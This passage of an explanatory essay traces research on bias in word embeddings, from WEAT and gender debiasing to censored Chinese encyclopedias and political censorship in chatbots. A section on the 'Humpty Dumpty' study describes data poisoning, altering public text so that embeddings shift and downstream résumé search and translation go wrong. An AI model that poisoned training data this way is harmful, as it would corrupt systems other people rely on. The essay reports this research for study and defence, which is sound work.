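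d = (average score in X − average score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

Here the averages are 0.10 and −0.15, and the standard deviation is about 0.135, so d is about 1.86. When the lists are of equal length, the maximum d is 2, which occurs if every word in X has the same score and every word in Y has the same lower score.

A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce such a gap by recalculating the statistic for every possible grouping of the words. The four words can be divided evenly between the two lists in six ways, which give 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.50. Only the real grouping reaches 0.50, but a random grouping would match it one time in six, so the evidence is poor. Longer lists make the test much more demanding, since sixteen words can be divided into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways.

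Caliskan and colleagues mostly used the word lists from the original psychological studies, and every association they tested appeared in the embedding:

| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American and African-American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
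| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

A random grouping would produce such a gap less than once in ten million tries for the flowers and insects, and less than once in 100 million for the names and pleasantness. For the careers result, which used only eight names and eight attribute words on each side, the probability was about one in 1,000. The two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because one measures variation among people and the other variation among words, so an effect of 1.81 for the embedding against 0.72 for people does not show that the embedding is more sexist than the people who took the test.

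Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to bring an interview. These names were also closer to pleasant words in the embedding, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. The match is suggestive, but it can't show that employers picked up their preferences from text. Such associations could also affect software. If a program rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is, changing an actor's name could lower the score, as Caliskan and colleagues pointed out in their 2016 draft.

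Later work found problems with the test. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that someone free to choose the attribute words could make almost any word look gendered relative to another. Researchers who took their lists from earlier studies gave up most of that freedom. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) argues that such studies usually rely on short lists and often include no neutral words for comparison.

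These criticisms cast doubt on the exact effect sizes but do not account for the overall pattern. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests on the Google News embedding, which a different program had learned from different text, and again found large effects. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer lists and also found European-American names closer to pleasant words. It found no clear difference between men's and women's names in positive and negative feeling, so these tests do not always show a bias.

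### Employment figures and a century of books

Caliskan and colleagues then compared the embedding with demographic data. They scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female terms than to male terms, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015. Scores for first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

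*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) found a looser fit in the Google News embedding. Employment accounted for about half of the variation in the occupations' gender scores (r² = 0.499), whereas a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81 per cent. The two teams used different embeddings, occupation lists and measures of distance. Such choices clearly affect the strength of the relationship, but they do not seem to determine whether it exists.

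Garg and colleagues, who were mainly interested in history, used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. All nine were trained with the same algorithm on American and other English-language texts, including books, so differences between them should come mainly from the text, as with the two Chinese encyclopedias. This makes the study good evidence for the first link in the feedback loop.

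On average, occupations lay closer to words for men than to words for women throughout the century. The gap narrowed steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more of these jobs. A single formula for converting the share of women in a job into its gender score worked nearly as well across all decades as formulas that allowed for the year. But it explained only about 24 per cent of the variation, so the embeddings reflect the average across jobs much better than the share of women in any single job.

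The adjectives associated with women also changed. In their 2017 draft, Garg and colleagues reported that "hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in the 1920s embedding but outside the top 100 by the 1990s, while "emotional" moved closer. Adjectives about intelligence became less associated with men after the 1960s, but adjectives about appearance showed no significant trend. Comparing the gender scores of all adjectives between decades, they found a sharp break between the 1960s and 1970s. This coincided with the height of the women's movement in the United States, but an embedding cannot show that the movement caused the change.

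To study ethnic stereotypes, the researchers used 20 surnames common among Asian Americans, most of them Chinese. In the 1910s, the adjectives most associated with these names, compared with white surnames, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By the 1990s the stereotype was milder, with adjectives such as "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". In embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001.

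The ethnic results are less secure than those for gender. Employment explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in how closely occupations were associated with Asian surnames, and 28 per cent for Hispanic surnames. Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans because their most common surnames are also common among white Americans.

### Removing the direction

Since Bolukbasi and colleagues could locate gender in the embedding, they could also try to take it out. They did not want to remove all of it, because a program needs to know that a grandmother is a woman. Their main method works as follows:

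1. Find the gender direction from the ten pairs of words.
2. Neutralise every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", by setting its position along that direction to zero.
3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only in gender and lie equally far to either side of the neutral point.

The second step needs a list of words to leave alone. The researchers picked 218 gendered words by their dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find similar ones, which gave 6,449 in the full vocabulary. They treated all other words as neutral. If w is a neutral word's arrow, g is an arrow of length 1 in the gender direction and w·g is the word's position along it, the new arrow is

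w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The numerator removes the gender component, and dividing by the remaining length stretches the arrow back to length 1. If "nurse" has a component of 0.3 towards women, removing it shortens the arrow to √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, and dividing by that length restores it to 1.

After neutralising, a word like "babysit" might still lie closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways unrelated to the gender direction. Equalising removes those other differences, so every neutral word, including "babysit", is exactly as far from "grandmother" as from "grandfather".

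The crowd workers then judged a new list of analogies from the corrected embedding. At least half the workers agreed that a pair was stereotyped for 6 per cent of the pairs, down from 19 per cent before the correction. The corrected embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and it still produced sensible pairs such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. Its score stayed at 57.0 on a standard set of analogy puzzles and changed by less than half a point on two tests of whether related words lie close together. A gentler version of the method, which kept more of the original distances between words, removed less of the stereotyping.

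Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to race and religion. They trained embeddings on about 56 million sentences from American users of the discussion site Reddit. Three groups can't be placed at the two ends of a single line, so the researchers averaged the embeddings of the words for all the groups, calculated how each word differed from that average, and looked for the main directions among those differences. The other steps were the same. The method could remove a racial component from a word, but the researchers could no longer say which group either end of a direction represented.

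They measured success by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for the groups and words from studies of stereotypes. A value of 1 would mean no similarity on average. After the correction, the average distance rose from 0.892 to 0.925 for race, from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion, and from 0.623 to 0.700 for gender.

This measure has a weakness because it averages across groups. If one group lies at a distance of 0.80 from the word "violent" and another at 0.90, the average is 0.85. Moving both away by 0.05 raises the average to 0.90 but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. The scores therefore show that group words and stereotype words moved apart, but not that the groups are treated alike.

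### What the correction left behind

The gender correction made exactly the change its formula specified, but most of the information about gender remained. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this in *Lipstick on a Pig* by ignoring the gender direction and examining where the supposedly neutral words lay relative to one another.

They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering program, given no information about gender, then divided the 1,000 corrected arrows into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction and about 50 per cent for a random division.

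For a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of 5,000 words to tell the formerly female words from the formerly male ones. It classified the other 4,000 with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent. They also reran three WEAT comparisons with men's and women's names. The associations with career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts all remained statistically significant, although the last was only just so.

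A small calculation shows why so much remained. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a position of 0.3 towards women, and the cosine between them is 0.60. Their shared gender component contributes 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, to that figure. After neutralising, the cosine is

(0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.56

The two words are still close to each other and to "caregiver" and "teacher". The typical change is even smaller, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupations had an average position of only 0.08 in either direction. A program can still connect "nurse" with other jobs that women usually do, even if it can no longer connect it with "she".

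Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this problem and called it indirect bias. "Receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women. After the correction, "receptionist" moved down the list of jobs closest to "softball", and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up. The example was promising, but they acknowledged that they had no reliable way to measure indirect bias in general.

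*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* helps reconcile the two results. It shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, removing the gender direction has the same effect as training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to the words that define the direction. In such a corpus, "nurse" would be as likely to appear near "he" as near "she". It could still often appear near "receptionist" and "caregiver", so the old groups would remain.

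Some of the remaining grouping may not reflect stereotypes. The most female words in Gonen and Goldberg's test included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A clustering program could separate many of these words by topic, with family and clothing in one group and sport in the other, and "rookie" and "training camp" should be grouped together anyway. The 92.5 per cent figure therefore overstates how much prejudice survived.

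A program that ranks job applicants can still disadvantage women when it uses corrected embeddings. If a company trains it on past decisions that favoured men, the program can learn to mark down words that mostly appear on women's résumés, even if the company removes names and pronouns. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that users should not rely on such corrections to make a system gender-neutral. They found a similar pattern with another method, which gathers gender information into one number during training so that users can delete that number. The clustering still matched the words' original gender leanings 85.6 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

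Manzini and colleagues repeated part of this analysis for their own method and also found that similar words still clustered together. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) treats the episode as a warning that bias can also remain in chatbots after post-training.

### The answer "doctor" was not allowed

The best-known evidence of bias in word embeddings, analogy puzzles such as "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", turned out to be the weakest. Many readers would expect an unbiased program to answer "doctor". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the standard code could not give that answer, because it excluded every word in the question. The rule makes sense for "man is to king", where the answer should be a new word, but for jobs it forces the program to name a different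 job for the woman.

Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and reran the famous examples on the Google News embedding. "Man is to doctor as woman is to" now gave "doctor" instead of "gynecologist", and "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "doctor" instead of "nurse". "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

These new answers do not show that the embedding is fair either. Without the rule, the program also tends to answer that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of puzzles falls from 74 to 21 per cent. It often returns a word from the question because that word is closest to the calculated point. An answer of "doctor" is therefore about as uninformative as "nurse" was when the program could not return "doctor".

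Bolukbasi and colleagues had stated the rule in an appendix, and they used a different formula to generate the 150 pairs for the crowd workers. That formula's results depended on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", it returned "midwife" at the settings they used, "nurse" with a slightly stricter limit on how far apart the two words in a pair could be, and "doctors" with an even stricter limit. "Gynecologist" could not appear because they had kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, and it ranked 51,839th.

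Choosing which answers to report adds another source of error. The first version of Manzini and colleagues' paper accidentally reversed its question about race. The program had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the analogy in the title. Later versions corrected the mistake and listed new examples, but Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce most of them. The paper gave "warzone" as an answer for Muslims, but the word ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues used the closest match to the method they could find.

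The other main results still hold because they do not depend on analogies. WEAT and the comparisons with employment use cosines directly, the studies of historical text use distances, and Gonen and Goldberg use clusters. The fall in stereotyped pairs from 19 to 6 per cent is also informative, since the same rules applied before and after the correction. But neither list could have included a pair like doctor–doctor, so both percentages describe only pairs of different words. Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings contain human biases but that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

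### Accurate or distorted

People disagree about whether these associations are errors. An embedding that places "nurse" near women may accurately reflect the fact that most nurses are women. After the WEAT paper came out, someone told Bryson, a co-author, that she had proved prejudices true. Bryson (2017) replied in a blog post that the paper showed only that some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality. Other biases have no such basis. For example, people find it easier to link "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left than the reverse, although left hands are not worse than right hands. The association between African-American names and unpleasant words also lacks such a basis, because no population statistic could show that a name is unpleasant.

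Even for jobs, the embeddings seem to reflect stereotypes more closely than actual employment. In their 2017 draft, Garg and colleagues tried to predict the gender scores of occupations in Google News from the share of women in each job and the crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was. When the model included both, only the ratings helped to predict the scores. The two measures overlap a good deal, so the model separates their effects only roughly. In the published paper, however, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to words for men in the historical embeddings, which employment alone cannot explain.

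Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) found that gender bias in political words correlated with gaps in women's political power, while bias in words about work and intellect correlated with economic gaps. Random sets of words predicted almost nothing. This supports the idea that embeddings record inequality fairly accurately. However, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied WEAT to text in dozens of languages and found the pattern its title describes. Richer countries tend to have smaller gaps between men and women in schooling and health, so if embeddings simply recorded inequality, stereotypes would probably be weaker in those countries.

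An embedding can also distort the text it learned from. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* found that word2vec exaggerates the gender association of words that already lean towards one gender, though on average it does not make most words more gendered than they are in the corpus. This is a small amplification in the first link of the loop, and it affects the words that carry stereotypes. Other researchers began to trace such associations to their sources in the corpus, as in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018).

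Age provides a cleaner test than occupation because the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, and found that women still appear younger than men across occupations. Delecourt called the pattern a "statistical distortion of reality", according to Walsh's article on the study for the University of California.

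Even researchers who agreed about accuracy could disagree about what developers should do. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that a link between men and programming might be a useful statistic in some applications, but they recommended using the corrected embeddings wherever possible. In their hypothetical example, a search engine that used the original embeddings might rank John's page above Mary's when both were computer science students. Narayanan, who co-wrote the WEAT paper, argued in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* against trying to sanitise language and in favour of explicit rules about what a system may do with it.

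Gonen and Goldberg's findings strengthen his case, since a developer who believes the bias is gone may stop checking for it. As an example of such a rule, Bryson cites phone keyboards, which learn from past usage which word is likely to come next but never complete certain offensive words. The rule changes the suggestions without changing the statistics behind them.

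## From biased documents to edited and censored ones, 2018 to 2021

Restricting the words a keyboard may suggest doesn't change the text it was trained on. Developers could also remove the documents from which a model learns stereotypes, but they would have to find them first. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Marc-Etienne Brunet and three colleagues in Toronto showed how to find them. They found that a small number of documents can have a large effect on a WEAT score, so whoever controls those documents has some control over what a model learns. Within three years, political scientists were using a version of WEAT on text censored by a government.

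### What one article contributes

The obvious way to measure an article's effect is to delete it, train the embedding again and see how much the WEAT score changes. Brunet and colleagues call this change the article's differential bias:

differential bias = score with the article − score without it

If the result is positive, the article adds to the bias. One of the two corpora held about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and this method would need a training run for each. It would also fail, because training starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical text give slightly different scores. The scores for this corpus averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.124, and most single articles change the score by far less than that deviation.

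They therefore estimated the change. The program they used, GloVe, first counts how often each word appears near every other word. The table of counts for a whole corpus is the sum of the tables for its articles, so deleting an article means subtracting its table. GloVe then looks for the word positions that best fit the counts. Brunet and colleagues held everything else constant and calculated how far the words used in the WEAT would move if the counts changed. Roughly,

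shift in a word ≈ change in the pull on it / how firmly the rest of the corpus holds it in place

Deleting one document can change a rare word's score much more than a common word's, because the rare word's score has a smaller denominator. Suppose, as an invented example, that a word's score is the share of its appearances that are near male terms. "Astronomy" appears 20 times, 5 of them near male terms, so it scores 0.25. Deleting an obituary that contains three of those five leaves 2 out of 17, or 0.12. "Science" appears 2,000 times, 500 of them near male terms, so it also scores 0.25. Deleting three of those 500 leaves 497 out of 1,997, which still rounds to 0.25.

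To check their estimates, the researchers deleted whole sets of articles and trained new embeddings on the rest. The estimated and actual scores agreed very closely (r² of at least 0.985). Deleting a set changed the score significantly for 38 of the 40 sets that the method had picked out, compared with 2 of the 36 sets chosen at random.

The main test measured whether science words lay closer to male terms than arts words did. In the other corpus, 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, deleting the articles that added most to this bias had these effects:

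| Articles deleted | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| 10 | −40% |
| 30 | −57% |
| 100 | −147% |
| 300 | −187% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the association reversed. Deleting 100 articles, about one in 300, took the score from 0.957 to roughly −0.45, with the arts now closer to men. In the *New York Times* corpus, deleting 1,000 articles, or 0.07 per cent, also reversed the association. The embeddings solved analogy puzzles about as well as before, so a developer who checked only their general quality would not have noticed the change.

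Most of the influential *New York Times* articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. But an events guide that mentioned an astronomy event hosted by a women's science group increased it. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so a search for articles that put "he" next to "physics" would have missed them.

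Astronomy comes up so often because "astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test, and rare words move most when the text changes. WEAT counts each of its eight science words equally, so a few obituaries of astronomers can shift the score without changing much about how the newspaper writes about science. The 0.07 per cent figure is therefore partly a result of how the test works, and it does not mean that the newspaper's sexism is confined to one article in 1,400. But the effect also appeared in another program and on another measure. Deleting 10,000 articles chosen for their effect on GloVe lowered the score in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11 and moved science and arts words along a gender direction like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

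### Changing a word's meaning on purpose

Someone who wants to influence a model usually can't delete articles from a newspaper's archive, but anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on social media. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) showed that altering text in a public corpus could make one word a close neighbour of another, or move a word from one group of related words to another.

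The change carried over to other programs that used the embeddings. A search engine for résumés put a chosen résumé at the top of its results, a program that finds company names in text missed some of them, and a translation program gave wrong translations. The developers of such programs might never see the altered text, because they often download embeddings that someone else has trained. Screening the corpus for odd sentences was a poor defence, because attackers could make the altered text look ordinary, and a strict filter also removed most of the genuine text.

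This is data poisoning, the deliberate placing of material in a training corpus to change the resulting model. Researchers have since tried it on large language models. *Humpty Dumpty* is good evidence that it can work on embeddings, but the paper reports laboratory attacks and does not show that anyone had carried one out outside the lab. A government that censors an encyclopedia usually wants to control what its citizens read and may not be thinking about software, but a model trained on the encyclopedia can still learn from the censored text.

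### Two encyclopedias and a Party newspaper

Yang and Roberts looked for this effect in Chinese. They compared Baidu Baike with Chinese-language Wikipedia, and the comparison depends on how censorship shaped both. The Chinese government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia intermittently after its launch in 2001 and completely from May 2015. According to research that Yang and Roberts cite, the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. After an earlier block in 2005, even editors outside mainland China wrote less, apparently because they had lost many of their readers.

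Baidu Baike took over much of the audience. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Its editors have to register under their real names, and on subjects such as national leaders they may cite only government outlets. The site returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on the activist Wu'erkaixi and on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square massacre.

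A developer with no interest in politics could have good reasons to choose Baidu Baike over Wikipedia. It is much larger, and embeddings trained on it do better on some tasks. The block kept Wikipedia small, which made the censored encyclopedia the more attractive source of training text.

Yang and Roberts compared word2vec embeddings of the two encyclopedias, and added a third set from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, covering 1947 to 2016. An ordinary WEAT compares two groups of words within one embedding, such as men's jobs and women's jobs. They changed it to compare the same words in two embeddings, with positive and negative words as the attribute words. The effect size is then

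d = (average score in Baidu Baike − average score in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of all the scores

Suppose "protest" scores −0.06 in Baidu Baike and 0.02 in Wikipedia, and "petition" scores 0.00 and 0.04. The averages are −0.03 for Baidu Baike and 0.03 for Wikipedia, the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.037, and d is about −1.6. A negative d means that Baidu Baike treats the topic less favourably than Wikipedia.

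Two embeddings learned separately may have different centres, which can make the cosines in one misleadingly high. Yang and Roberts corrected for this by centring both and putting them on the same scale. They also dropped six words that did not appear in both vocabularies.

They studied ten topics. For most, three native speakers of Chinese agreed on one central word, listed the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia, and kept those that clearly belonged to the topic. The list for collective action included "sit-in", "hunger strike" and "petition", while the one for social control included "police work" and "counter-terrorism". They also used two pairs of word lists to measure how favourably the embeddings represented each topic. One pair came from research on Party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracy as chaotic and declining. The other came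 from a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative words.

| Topic | Baidu Baike, stability or chaos | Baidu Baike, positive or negative | *People's Daily*, stability or chaos | *People's Daily*, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.97 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
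| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Figures the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

All the figures are relative to Wikipedia. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the gap for the Communist Party is very large. Yang and Roberts had predicted a direction for each topic, and 18 of the 20 comparisons between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia matched their predictions, including the four topics not shown here. Some individual results are weak. For example, the difference for democracy on the stability words was only just significant. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

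Collective action was clearly closer to chaos in the embeddings trained on Baidu Baike and the *People's Daily* than in those trained on Wikipedia, but the differences on the general list were small and could easily be due to chance. The embeddings seem to reflect the particular message that protest brings disorder, rather than a general dislike of protest. Freedom shows the same pattern in Baidu Baike, while democracy comes out worse on both lists.

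### Denounced people with few pages

Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to place people the Party denounces, such as the Dalai Lama and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo, closer to negative words. It did so for the words about chaos, but on the general list it placed them more favourably than Wikipedia did. The *People's Daily* showed no clear hostility towards them on either list.

They attribute this to a lack of text. They counted the pages in each encyclopedia that linked to 18 of these people, and Wikipedia had more for two thirds of them despite being a sixteenth of the size. When a name rarely appears, its embedding is based on little text, and Brunet and colleagues had already found that the embeddings of rare words shift most easily. A few unusual sentences could shift such a name's embedding in either direction.

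Lack of text explains an uncertain result better than it explains a favourable one. Another possible explanation is that the surviving text is fairly neutral, because censors who want people to forget a dissident have little reason to publish attacks on him. Yang and Roberts did not test this. Their method also can't assess a name that censors have removed completely, because it only compares words that appear in both corpora.

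This kind of censorship leaves text out, so it is harder to detect than the stereotypes in earlier studies, which came from text in the corpus. A researcher can search a corpus for sentences that call women bad at mathematics. But the researcher must already know about the Democracy Wall, where Beijing residents put up posters calling for reform in the late 1970s, to notice that an encyclopedia has no page on it.

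Missing text may also lead a chatbot to invent things. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. One Chinese model answered that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed or kept out much of the information on subjects such as protests from Chinese text, and that models can make up answers when they have little information about a subject. But a developer's filter can also produce wrong answers, and we can't tell from this answer alone which happened.

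Gaps in the text are probably only part of the reason that Chinese chatbots avoid these subjects. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the time and GPT-4o never did. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English, where the information is easy to find. Pan and Xu found that they did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese and foreign models also differed less on less sensitive questions. These results suggest that developers apply rules to comply with Chinese regulations, although Pan and Xu say their study can't establish the cause. Comparing languages this way also assumes that training in Chinese has a limited effect on a model's answers in English, which may not be true.

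Omissions in an answer are harder to notice than refusals. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, counted both in what 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia wrote about political figures. They found both across the range of models, not only in the Chinese ones, and mostly in forms that suited each provider's home audience.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

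Yang and Roberts tested whether differences between embeddings affect how programs label news headlines as positive or negative, a task that companies use in recommending news and predicting share prices. They labelled about 5,000 general headlines from the Chinese platform Toutiao by hand and trained the programs on the positive and negative ones. They then tested the programs on more than 12,000 headlines from Google News, which they had also labelled and which contained the political words from their ten topics.

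The program turns each headline into numbers by averaging the embeddings of its words. Yang and Roberts trained three kinds of classifier on these averages, using Baidu Baike embeddings in one version of each and Wikipedia embeddings in the other. The headlines and labels were identical, so any systematic difference between the two versions had to come from the embeddings.

| Classifier | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Wikipedia |
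|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Support vector machine | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| TextCNN, a neural network | 82.8% | 81.6% |

A developer comparing the two sets of embeddings by accuracy would see almost no difference, and might pick Baidu Baike for its slight lead. But two classifiers can each get 20 headlines in 100 wrong and still make opposite mistakes, if one usually mistakes good news about protests for bad news and the other does the reverse. All three kinds of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about Party leaders more positively, with Baidu Baike embeddings than with Wikipedia embeddings.

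One of the headlines quoted Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan: "Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does". The human label was positive, and so was the Naive Bayes classifier's label when it used Wikipedia embeddings. With Baidu Baike embeddings, the classifier labelled the headline negative. The Chinese original contains the word for "freedom" as well as "democracy", and both words are closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike embeddings.

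A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each word has a single score, with positive words above zero. "Hope" scores 0.3 in both embeddings, and the names Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan and Hong Kong all score zero. "Democracy" scores 0.1 in Wikipedia and −0.3 in Baidu Baike, and "freedom" scores 0.2 and −0.2. The six words then average 0.10 in Wikipedia and −0.03 in Baidu Baike, so the label changes from positive to negative even though the headline and the training labels are the same. The real classifier used 300 numbers per word, and Yang and Roberts did not work out how much each word contributed.

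The effect on the classifiers was smaller and less consistent than the differences between the embeddings. The embeddings differed most on the Communist Party, but on headlines about the Party two of the three classifiers showed no significant difference and the third was borderline. In TextCNN, the most accurate classifier, the differences for freedom and collective action were less than half as large as in Naive Bayes, and there was no significant difference for democracy and elections. When Yang and Roberts included neutral headlines, TextCNN's differences for freedom and collective action were no longer significant either, though it still rated headlines about Party leaders more positively with the Baidu Baike embeddings. They consider their conclusions largely unchanged, but it seems fairer to say that the bias towards Party leaders is well supported and the bias against democratic ideas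 depends on the classifier.

### Separating censorship from everything else

The differences between the embeddings come from the text, but it is hard to show that censorship made the text different. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong may write about democracy differently from people in Beijing even when nobody is reviewing their edits. Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Censorship affects who becomes an editor, what editors know, what they are willing to write and which edits get through, so nobody knows what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain. They used Wikipedia as the closest available approximation, although the block had affected it too.

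In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked seven Western models the same questions in Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese-language Wikipedia articles, then used it to test whether the models' answers resembled censored text. The classifier had correctly sorted 91 per cent of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

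On sensitive subjects, four of the seven models gave answers that looked more censored in Simplified characters. Many of the two Claude models' answers looked censored in Traditional characters, but almost none did in Simplified. Llama 3.2, one of the four, also showed a difference on random nouns, which censors have no reason to care about. Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but they count a difference in refusals as evidence whichever script has more. The results suggest that censored text affects some models, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from censorship and how much from other differences between the places that use each script.

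Studies that compare models by country have a similar problem, because Chinese and American models differ in training data, design and the laws that apply to them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore changed one detail of a request at a time and gave each version to the same model. Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. This fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors leave much criticism online but remove posts that could bring people together. The study shows that the refusals follow a political pattern, but not whether the pattern comes from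 the training text or from rules added later.

The most direct way to test how training text affects a model is to change the text and train the model again, as Brunet and colleagues did with newspaper articles. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a later test of this kind, in which researchers used Chinese state-coordinated media and got more pro-government answers.

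### What would an unbiased "democracy" look like?

Even if researchers could isolate the effect of censorship, they would still have to decide what a model should learn about democracy. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues could place "nurse" equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather", and most people would accept that as fair. Placing "democracy" equally far from "stability" and "chaos" would be a political claim that many people in both Beijing and Washington would reject.

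The headline experiment has this problem too. Human labelers marked Tsai's hope for Hong Kong as positive and an army commander's tough support for "stability maintenance" there as negative. A loyal Party member might have reversed both labels. Judged against the human labels, the Wikipedia version also made political mistakes. It rated a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive, while the Baidu Baike version and the human labelers rated it as negative.

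Yang and Roberts ask what "unbiased" would mean for concepts like these and how anyone could test it. The only answer they can suggest is a corpus that excludes no ideas in advance. This standard concerns how people produce the text and doesn't require them to agree on what it should say. It is still hard to apply, because developers who receive a finished corpus may not know which views are missing. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that more data, more computing power and better algorithms will not be enough to solve the problem. He points to experiments with "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary people discuss what they want from AI systems and their conclusions help train those systems. But people living under heavy censorship would find it hard to speak freely in such an assembly.

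Others have looked for standards to apply to a model's answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) treats complete neutrality as impossible and proposes eight ways to approximate it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the company's working definition of political bias, with the aim of measuring it automatically. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts to check whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike.

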